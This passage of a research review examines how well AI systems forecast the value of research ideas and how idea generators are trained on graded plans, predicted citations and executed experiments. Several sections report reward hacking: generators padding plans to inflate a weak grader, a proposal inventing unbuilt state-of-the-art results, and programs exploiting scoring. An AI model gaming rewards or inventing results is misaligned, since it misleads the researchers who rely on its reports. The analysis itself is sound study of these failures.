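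On 1,750 pairs from Wen's team, the best small model scored 67.5 percent. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4 percent for GPT-4.1 without training, but the relevant comparison is the trained system's 77 percent. Still, 67.5 percent is respectable for a small model on pairs another team had collected.

They also trained some models to explain their choices, hoping that researchers could check the reasoning. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training and, when penalized for short answers, repeated a few sentences. Another model's explanations often cited an idea as "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. That model was still 71 percent accurate, so a model can make correct forecasts without giving sensible explanations.

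### What an accuracy of 64 or 77 percent is worth

Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret as a correlation. If a forecaster's scores and the eventual results are both normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the chance of picking the better of two random ideas is

$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The table uses this formula to show how good a result a laboratory could expect if it had 100 ideas and tested only the one with the best forecast.

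| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with results | Expected result of the top idea (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.39 |

Even 64 percent accuracy would therefore be valuable when a generator has many ideas and each test is expensive, provided the accuracy holds for the generator's own ideas. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, so their models would probably do worse on random pairs, many of which have closer scores.

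Noise in the results also limits how well a forecaster can score. In the earlier example, each idea is executed once, and its true quality has a correlation of only 0.5 with its result. Even a forecaster who knew every idea's true quality would pick the better-scoring of two ideas only 67 percent of the time. A low forecasting score on ideas executed once can therefore reflect noisy tests as well as poor judgment.

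### Forecasts for 415 small experiments

A research agent usually has to judge its own ideas, which nobody has filtered for publication. *rTaste* tested six frontier models on this in October 2026, using seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model read the text and code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. This produced 415 experiments.

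For every experiment, the agent named a measurement and a threshold in advance. It then stated the probability that the result would pass the threshold and ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. After all the forecasts were in, a separate executor, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. Each attempt had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and 412 of the 415 experiments produced a result. Three models then audited the results, and two others searched for earlier work. Together they judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

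The study measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192. Forecasting each paper's experiments from the success rate on the other six papers gave 0.240, so the agents' forecasts contained some information about their own experiments.

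The agents' research did not measurably improve their forecasts, however. A fresh copy of the same model made forecasts from only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments, without seeing the code or searching the literature. The agents' scores were better by 0.006, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, which was better than the agents' result.

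A model's Brier score also depends on how hard its experiments are to predict. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol often set strict thresholds that experiments rarely pass, which makes the results easier to forecast. The last column below shows the score each model would get by predicting its own overall pass rate for every experiment.

| Model | Experiments that passed | Brier score of the model's forecasts | Score from always stating that pass rate |
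|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

GPT-6 Luna would have done better by stating 29 percent every time. The comparison is slightly unfair to all six models, because nobody knew the pass rates in advance.

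### First choices and missed thresholds

The agents' rankings were less useful than their forecasts. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick from five. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' top choice 3 percentage points more often, with a confidence interval of −8 to 15 points. It was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

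The agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they wrote them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first. When models listed obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, their lists included 61 percent of the experiments the agents wrote first, compared with 35 percent of those written fifth. Experiments ranked first also passed their thresholds more often than those ranked last (47 percent versus 29 percent), so the agents may have been choosing predictable experiments over informative ones.

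Whether an experiment passed its threshold is a poor measure of how informative it was. Model reviewers judged half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds to be informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and a fifth of the sound experiments that passed to be inconclusive. In one case, four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, and the fourth had set it at 8 and missed, but the reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis.

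A generator rewarded for passing its tests would learn to set low thresholds. One rewarded for accurate forecasts could do equally well by proposing experiments with obvious results. Neither reward measures how much a laboratory learns from the test.

Language models made all the value judgments in *rTaste*, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. The auditors saw the results before ranking the experiments and tended to rank sound experiments higher if they had passed, which would favour any agent that picked likely passes. *rTaste* had no human comparison group. The forecast scores are more reliable, because a rerun of the executor's code on a new machine determined whether each result passed.

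Models can be much better at using results than at predicting them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design one experiment after another while a separate agent wrote the code. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A researcher can correct a bad guess with the next experiment when results arrive within hours, but not when a hypothesis takes 22 years to test. Skill at this kind of research is therefore weak evidence of skill at long forecasts.

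### Agreement with expert judgment

Many research proposals have no result to compare a forecast with, so some studies use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77 percent.

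A model that guessed at random would score at least 60 percent on 92 pairs about 4 percent of the time, and the top score among many models is more likely to reflect luck than the score of a model chosen in advance. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it in a November 2026 rerun. Newer models are therefore not steadily catching up on this test, although 92 pairs are too few to detect small improvements.

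The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68 percent for strongly held judgments made after discussion, and to 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. The models had no such discussion. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

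When both proposals in a pair addressed the same research question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, so their choices may partly reflect directness rather than likely success. Fable 5 was 69 percent accurate on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. In the study by Wen's team, experts predicted results no better than chance. A value model that scored 100 percent on expert preferences might therefore predict validation poorly. However, the two groups of experts judged different things, since AI safety researchers also have to consider whether a proposal is important.

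In *rTaste*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models, judging proposals one at a time, could recognize unsound methods before anyone spent resources on them. The test used 1,099 real proposals, with labels based on reviewers' judgments. They found that the models were strongly biased toward approval. A model with this bias might still rank proposals correctly, but it would be a poor filter because it would approve almost all of them.

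### Betting on scientific claims

Markets can combine many experts' forecasts and reward the accurate ones. In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures", contracts that would pay $1 if a scientific claim turned out to be true. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the market's estimate of the claim's probability is 30 percent, and anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price changes.

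Psychologists and economists later used such markets to predict which published findings would replicate. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had researchers trade on the outcomes of psychology experiments that other teams were repeating. A price above 50 cents counted as a prediction of success. The market was right on 29 of 41 studies (71 percent), while a survey of the traders before it opened was right on 58 percent. But only 16 of the 41 replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61 percent of the time.

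They also used the prices to infer how probable each hypothesis was before the original experiment, and the median was 9 percent. The protein hypothesis needs this kind of interim estimate, although the traders here had access to the original results.

The advantage of prediction markets over surveys shrank as more results came in. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 replications from four projects, about half of which succeeded. Markets were right 73 percent of the time and surveys 71 percent. For a laboratory with a limited budget, surveying a panel of experts may therefore be nearly as good as running a market.

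In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) later used a market to help decide which studies to repeat. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but so did four of the bottom 12, which the team would have missed by repeating only the most promising studies.

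Traders in prediction markets can forecast whether a published finding will replicate more easily than whether a new hypothesis will succeed, because only the finding has an original study they can examine. A small sample or a barely significant result in that study is a useful warning that the replication may fail.

Long delays also weaken the incentive to trade. Suppose a contract on the protein hypothesis costs 4 cents and pays $1 after 22 years if the hypothesis is validated, and a scientist has good reason to believe the true chance is 5 percent. The expected profit is 25 percent, which is about 1 percent a year. The scientist could earn more from most savings accounts, so the price would stay wrong. Paying interest on the money in the market would help, but traders would still have to wait decades to learn whether they were good at predicting.

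AI systems have recently become as good as people at forecasting public events over the short term. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

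These results show that AI systems can weigh current evidence and state sensible probabilities, which a value model also has to do. But forecasters of public events can use news coverage, polls and long records of similar events. They have much less evidence for judging an untested hypothesis about a little-studied protein, so parity on public events does not imply parity on new hypotheses.

### When many experts expect the wrong answer

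Matrix multiplication shows how long experts can share an expectation without a decisive test. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ operations. Over decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent for very large tables from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the smallest possible exponent to be 2.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper adds a proof that nothing faster is possible and includes a formalization of the exponent in Lean.

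The experts had plenty of evidence, but it could not distinguish a true exponent of 2 from one of 2.25, because they would expect every improvement from 3 to 2.37 in either case. Decades of progress could make researchers more confident in 2 without making it any more likely to be right than 2.25.

A value model trained on expert opinion would have made the same mistake, giving a low score to a proposal to prove that no method can beat 2.25, although that result turned out to be half of the answer. The example shows the risk of treating consensus as an outcome, but a single case cannot show how often experts are wrong, and people remember surprises better than the many problems that turned out as expected.

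### From months to years

Most of these forecasts concern outcomes that arrive quickly, or that had already arrived when the researchers built the test.

| Evidence | What settles the forecast | Typical time needed |
|---|---|---|
| *rTaste* | A small computer experiment | Under an hour |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | A research project | About 100 hours of work |
| Mule and colleagues | Scores already on a leaderboard | None |
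| Metaculus comparison | Public events | Weeks or months |
| Replication markets | A repeated experiment | Usually months |
| *TASTE* | Expert preference | No outcome |

Two benchmarks test predictions over a slightly longer period. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models given evidence from 2021 to 2024 can predict which 2025 papers will win awards or attract the most citations. Agents generally did better when they had more steps to examine the evidence. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that appeared in 2026. The models' ideas matched the later work much less closely than those of human research communities did.

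Both benchmarks cover about a year and measure what researchers noticed or chose to study, not whether a claim was true. A generator could do well on either by following research trends. Models trained on citations have the same weakness.

To measure accuracy over years, researchers would first need to record dated forecasts for specific hypotheses, each with an agreed test and deadline. Laboratories would then need to include a random sample of the hypotheses with low forecasts in their tests, just as they would recheck some that fail an assay. *rTaste* met this second requirement by running every experiment, but no laboratory could afford to run every clinical trial.

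Measuring a forecaster's skill also requires many outcomes. Suppose 4 percent of drug hypotheses succeed, and a forecaster can divide them into two equal groups with success rates of 6 and 2 percent. That skill would be very useful, but laboratories would need final results for about 190 hypotheses in each group before the difference was twice its standard error. The Brier score would barely improve, falling from 0.0384 for a forecaster who always said 4 percent to 0.0380.

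Researchers could avoid some of the wait by testing forecasts on the past. They could train a language model only on text from before 2004, ask it about hypotheses that were new at the time, and compare its answers with what scientists had learned by 2026. The training data would have to exclude all later text, because even a textbook's choice of topics can reveal which ideas succeeded. The list of hypotheses would also have to include those that failed or disappeared, many of which left no record.

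Such a test should report accuracy separately for outcomes after one, five and ten years, and compare it with the success rate of similar hypotheses known at the time. It should also report results for fields absent from the model's training examples. Mule and colleagues' small model no longer outperformed GPT-5 when the subject and period changed, even though the new test still involved benchmark scores. A model that forecasts drug trials over 22 years would face larger changes in both the science and the testing methods.

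## Training idea generators on estimates and on executed results

Researchers have trained idea generators on estimates such as a grade for the written plan or a prediction of how often other scientists will cite the idea. When an experiment takes minutes instead of years, they have also trained generators on its result.

| Training signal | What one score requires | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
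| Graded plan | A call to a language model | The plan has the features on a checklist |
| Predicted citations | A call to a model trained on older papers | The idea resembles ideas that other researchers cited |
| Executed result | Working code and an experiment, in one case 25 minutes on eight graphics processors | The idea did well on one benchmark, as one executor implemented it |

### Grading plans against a checklist

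In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. They took the grading criteria from published papers. For each paper, one model described the research goal and listed 15 features that a good plan should have, and a second model chose the ten that make up the rubric.

The generator received only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the generator from before training, also received the rubric, so it could check the plan for specific features. A feature counted only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and keeping costs down. The reward was the fraction of the rubric that the plan satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. Without a length limit, the plans had grown much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to cover each item.

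Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons, and its plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results in 73 percent of comparisons, but they found it more feasible in only 36 percent. Nobody carried out the plans, and reviewers' expectations barely correlated with the results in the 2025 execution trial, so the 73 percent is weak evidence that the trained model's plans would work better.

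The grader also became less reliable during training. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising, but those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the plan-writing model from step 100. Claude also helped select the training examples and was one of the three judges in the final automatic evaluation, so the human comparison is the more independent test.

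A rubric describes how one team solved a problem, so a different but equally good plan can lose points. The machine-learning rubrics also came only from papers accepted by leading conferences, which provide few examples of plausible plans that failed. The model may have learned mostly good planning habits, since a version trained only on medical goals improved by 15 percent on machine-learning goals, where medical knowledge helps little.

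Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, rewarded improvement between drafts instead. A scoring model compared each draft with the previous one and with the idea in a real paper. A model separate from the scorer suggested changes, which made it harder for the generator to earn rewards by repeating the suggestions. But if the scores are consistent, the improvements add up to the last draft's score minus the first draft's, so the generator could earn more by starting with a worse draft. Potential-based shaping avoids this by counting rewards from before the first draft is written.

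### Predicting citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations as the outcome. Its dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair came from the same field and year, and one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper. The best version was right on 83.1 percent of pairs from 2025, a later period than its training data covered, up from 71.7 percent before training.

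They then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. The average reward is therefore always one half, so the rewards cannot show whether the ideas are improving.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models compare ideas generated before and after training. By majority vote, these models chose the larger generator's post-training idea for 81.5 percent of papers. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement over an even split did not depend on the citation data.

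The judge was trained on papers published through 2024, and the generator's source papers came from 2025, so the two sets did not overlap. The three evaluating models were not trained on the citation pairs. However, they are language models like the judge and may share its biases. Nobody tested any of the ideas.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five levels by citations per year. They had a language model extract each paper's goal and idea, and told it to leave out the results. They used half of the papers to train a reward model to predict the level and the other half to train the idea generator, which reduced the chance that the reward model would recognize the generator's training papers.

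The reward model chose the correct level 48.0 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent by chance, and was within one level 90.6 percent of the time. Three GPT models then judged whether the generator's ideas were impactful compared with the real paper's idea for the same goal:

| Judge | Before training | After imitating real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
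| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three judges rated the ideas highest after reinforcement learning, but their scores differed so much that "51.7 percent impactful" has no clear meaning. In one proposal, the generator wrote that its method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it. Invented results like these could raise the scores from both the reward model and the judges, even if they were trained on different papers.

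In both studies, the delay is short only because the citations of old papers are already known.

### Running the ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si and colleagues used the results of experiments as the reward. Their *implementer* has a language model write ten versions of the code for each idea, allows up to two repairs if a version does not fit into the existing program, and passes on the first version that fits. The *scheduler* finds free graphics processors, and the *worker* runs the experiment and uploads the result, which the generator can use in the next round. An idea whose code fails scores zero, so the choice of executor affects the reward, as the comparison of Claude and GPT-5 showed.

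The results were first used for evolutionary search, which leaves the generating model's parameters unchanged. Each new prompt included some earlier ideas and their scores. At first, half of the new ideas were variants of ones that had beaten the existing method, and half were deliberately different. The share of variants grew with each round.

Ten rounds of search on the post-training task raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8 percent. On the pre-training task, search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The 69.4 percent is the highest score among 500 ideas, measured on the same problems that guided the search, so it is probably a little too high. This overestimate could explain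 the lead over the student, but it is very unlikely to explain the 21-point gain over the model's initial accuracy.

Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's parameters. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training task, but the best idea in each round did not improve on either task. At the start of the pre-training run, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two simple changes to the program, and by the end, 119 were.

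The generator could have achieved the whole increase in average reward by proposing ideas that ran more often, without proposing better ones. The pre-training reward is 1 divided by the trained model's loss, a measure of its errors. The original program's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program, the increase in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63 to 80 percent. The generator also wrote shorter reasoning as training continued, and ideas from long reasoning had more often failed to run.

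This training took much more compute than the search on the same task. Each experiment takes 25 minutes on eight processors, so testing 128 ideas in each of 68 rounds takes about 29,000 processor-hours. The search tried 800 ideas, which takes about 2,700 processor-hours.

### Why the best idea matters more than the average

A laboratory can discard a hundred failed ideas if the next one works, whereas a program that answers customers' questions needs good answers on average, because each customer receives a different one. A laboratory also gains nothing from making the same discovery twice, as *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* (2022) points out, so 119 versions of two simple changes are worth little more than one good version of each.

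Suppose one generator's ideas always score 0.50, while each idea from a second generator has a 1 percent chance of scoring 0.70 and otherwise scores 0.45. Training that maximizes the average score would favour the first generator, because the second averages only 0.4525. But 100 ideas from the second generator have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that scores 0.70.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the objective to favour the highest scores. During training, an attempt $a$ with reward $R(a)$ has the weight

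$$w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. With $\beta = 30$, the second generator's rare idea has a weight of about 95, and each of its ordinary ideas about 0.05. The method also starts many attempts from promising earlier solutions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model separately on each problem, using 25,600 attempts at a cost of about $500 per problem. The system improved the best known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and wrote a program for graphics processors that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. A computer can accurately score solutions to these problems. If the scores came from a noisy laboratory test, training this way would favour lucky results.

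Another remedy is to reward variety. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to the task score, and on five of six mathematical problems this gave better average results than the task score alone. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalizing similar ideas and saw no clear benefit, so it probably matters how variety is rewarded.

Ideas can converge even when the value model is more accurate. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a value model on the history of changes to software, including failed changes, and used its predictions as the reward for the idea generator. They compared three versions of the value model. The generator's most common family of methods accounted for 49.1 percent of its ideas with the least accurate version, which chose the better of two changes 55 percent of the time, and 62.5 percent with the most accurate, which did so 83 percent of the time. If one family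 is better on average, an accurate model rewards it more consistently.

Their correction lowers the rewards of families that usually score well, except for the best idea from each family in a group. They tested the generator by executing its ideas for a commercial recommender system:

| Source of ideas | First idea succeeded | Success within three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
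| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| REI without the correction | 68% | 79% |
| REI with the correction | 69% | 83% |

This result is better evidence for training on estimates than a language model's opinion of the ideas would be, because it depended on whether the ideas worked. The correction helped little with the first idea and somewhat more with three ideas. Unlike the general-purpose models, REI had also learned from the history of the system it was improving, so its advantage may not carry over to a field with few recorded outcomes.

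### Why the winning estimate is too high

Even if a value model's errors average zero, the idea with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, explain that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated as well as good. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

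Suppose the true values of a generator's ideas have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in estimating them have an independent standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed around zero. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.24. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1 percent of ideas, ranked by estimate, have an average estimate of 6.0. True differences account for a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so the average true value of these ideas is a fifth of 6.0, or 1.2, and the other 4.8 is error.

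The gap grows with the number of ideas:

| Number of ideas | Average estimate of the top idea | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Choosing by the estimate is still worthwhile, because a random idea would average zero. But anyone who took the estimates literally would expect five times the actual result.

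Auctions can have the same effect on the winner. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The gap suggests that many winners had unusually optimistic estimates, though it does not prove that they overpaid. Executed results can mislead in the same way. In *The Implementation Lottery*, the best-scoring ideas did much less well when they were implemented afresh. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends confirming such winners independently, which requires at least one more experiment for each.

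### When a generator learns the value model's errors

A generator trained on estimates of how good ideas are can learn to produce more ideas whose estimates are too high, whereas choosing from a fixed set of ideas can only exploit the errors already in that set.

Suppose 10 percent of a generator's proposals include an impressive but useless extra experiment, and the value model overrates those proposals by 2 points. With the same spreads as before, about half of the top 1 percent will include the experiment. If the generator learns to match that rate, half of its next batch will include it. About 93 percent of the new top 1 percent will then include it, and after one more round that share will be over 99 percent. This feature alone will have raised the average estimate by nearly 2 points without changing the true value.

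The unnecessary details in Goel and colleagues' later plans fit this pattern. Averaging over many proposals does not remove such an error, because nearly all of them contain it. Another grader with different weaknesses may reveal it, as Claude did, but would not reveal a weakness that both graders share.

### Missing outcomes

Test results could correct a value model's errors, but laboratories normally test only the ideas they choose. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which must grant a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it.

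Suppose a value model gives hypotheses about enzymes an 8 percent chance of success and hypotheses about receptors 2 percent, when the true chance is 5 percent for both. A laboratory that tests only hypotheses rated at 5 percent or more will test the enzyme hypotheses, and the results will gradually bring their estimate down toward 5 percent. It will not test the receptor hypotheses, so their estimate will stay at 2 percent. Testing only highly rated hypotheses therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. The generator will also learn to stop proposing receptor hypotheses, and eventually there will be none to test.

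De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when outcomes are known only for the cases people selected, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with expert judgment where experts consistently agree. This is risky for new research, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

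Every proposal can be tested when each test takes few resources. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, used the outcomes of 40,733 proposals for 12 computational tasks to train a model that screens new proposals for the same tasks. When the model discarded half of a new set, it kept 82 percent of the proposals that were in the top 5 percent for usefulness. A laboratory that tested only the proposals the model kept would find about 1.6 times as many of the best ideas per test, but would miss 18 percent of them. It would also need thousands of results to train such a model.

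### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to test some rejected ideas at random. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 hypotheses a year and a laboratory can test 50. The laboratory tests 45 favourites and five hypotheses drawn at random from the remaining 955. If the favourites succeed 6 percent of the time and the rest 2 percent, the laboratory can expect 2.8 validated results a year, compared with 3 if it tested only favourites.

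The laboratory then has to weight each result by the inverse of its hypothesis's chance of selection, or the favourites will dominate the value model's training data. Each favourite was certain to be tested and counts once, while each of the other hypotheses had a 5 in 955 chance, so each random result counts 191 times. The weighted estimate is right on average but very unstable. About 19 of the 955 hypotheses would succeed if the laboratory tested them all, but the estimate from five tests will be zero about 90 percent of the time and at least 191 otherwise. The laboratory could reduce this instability by giving promising but rejected ideas a higher chance of selection than hopeless ones, which would lower the weights on the ideas most likely to succeed.

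The weights are correct only if every idea had some chance of being tested and the laboratory knows that chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out a further difficulty when the person choosing has information that is missing from the records. This happens, for example, when a scientist picks receptors because of something they noticed in an unrecorded conversation. Having a computer choose at random avoids this problem.

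Retraining the value model on new outcomes can remove errors that the generator has learned to exploit, but this is slow when tests are slow. In the earlier calculation, a laboratory needed about 280 tests of each kind to distinguish success rates of 4 and 8 percent, while a generator can learn to exploit an error in a few rounds of training. Each retrained model will have new errors, so engineers should limit how far the generator can change before the next results arrive.

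Keeping the uncertainty in each estimate takes fewer resources. Suppose the ideas' true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the value model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the ideas and 3 for the other half. Almost all of the top 1 percent by raw estimate come from the half with larger errors, and their true values average 0.77. If engineers first multiply each estimate by the share of its variance that reflects true differences, 1/2 for the first half and 1/10 for the second, the true values of the top 1 percent average 1.71. Engineers need to know how large the errors are to make this correction, and they need outcomes to learn that. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to make a better choice.

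This correction favours familiar ideas, so by itself it would leave even more outcomes missing. An uncertain idea may still be worth testing, even though its reward should be cautious. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments by weighing the expected loss from testing a less promising hypothesis against the information the test would provide. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly recommends reserving some capacity for research that could reveal the selector's mistakes.

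### Dividing a budget among directions

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system that divides a fixed number of experiments among research directions. In each round, a language model groups all the ideas into directions and ranks both the directions and the untested ideas within them. For each available slot, it then decides whether to exploit a highly ranked direction or explore a neglected one, and chooses an idea within that direction in the same way.

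In one task, AIM had to choose training data for a language model. In the third round, it gave two slots to the direction it ranked first. One went to the top idea, which scored 0.119. The other, an exploratory slot, went to an idea ranked fifth out of six, which scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far. Without the exploratory slot, AIM would have learned less about how poor its ranking was.

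A separate auditor discards results from programs that exploit the scoring method. If a program tests a different idea from the one AIM chose, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the program, so the score applies to the idea that was tested. A planner decides how many ideas to run at once. Running more at once saves time but gives AIM fewer chances to use one result before choosing the next idea.

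AIM averaged 67.0 percent on five tasks that involved making programs faster, compared with 65.4 for the next best system, and 55.8 percent on five longer tasks, compared with 50.9. Removing the grouping and ranking lowered its score on one task from 90.5 to 85.9, and replacing the planner with five rounds of five ideas lowered it to 88.1. These are small differences from a few runs. On the task of choosing training data, a system that kept refining its best program scored 82.7 and AIM scored 61.8, so spreading the budget is not always best.

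Choi and colleagues also calculate how many directions to try. If $G$ of $K$ directions are good and nobody knows which, the chance that $C$ different directions include at least one good one is

$$P=1-\binom{K-G}{C}\bigg/\binom{K}{C}$$

If $G$ of $K$ directions are good, trying $(K/G)\ln(1/\delta)$ of them is enough to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 directions, five of them good, this rule gives about 46 tries for a 90 percent chance of success, while the exact formula gives 37.

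The calculation assumes that trying a direction shows whether it is good, which is rarely true in drug research. If 8 percent of hypotheses in a good direction succeed, a laboratory would need 28 tests there for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Giving 37 directions 28 tests each would take 1,036 tests, or about 21 years at 50 a year. A forecast that ruled out half of the poor directions without losing a good one would leave 19 directions and save about ten years.
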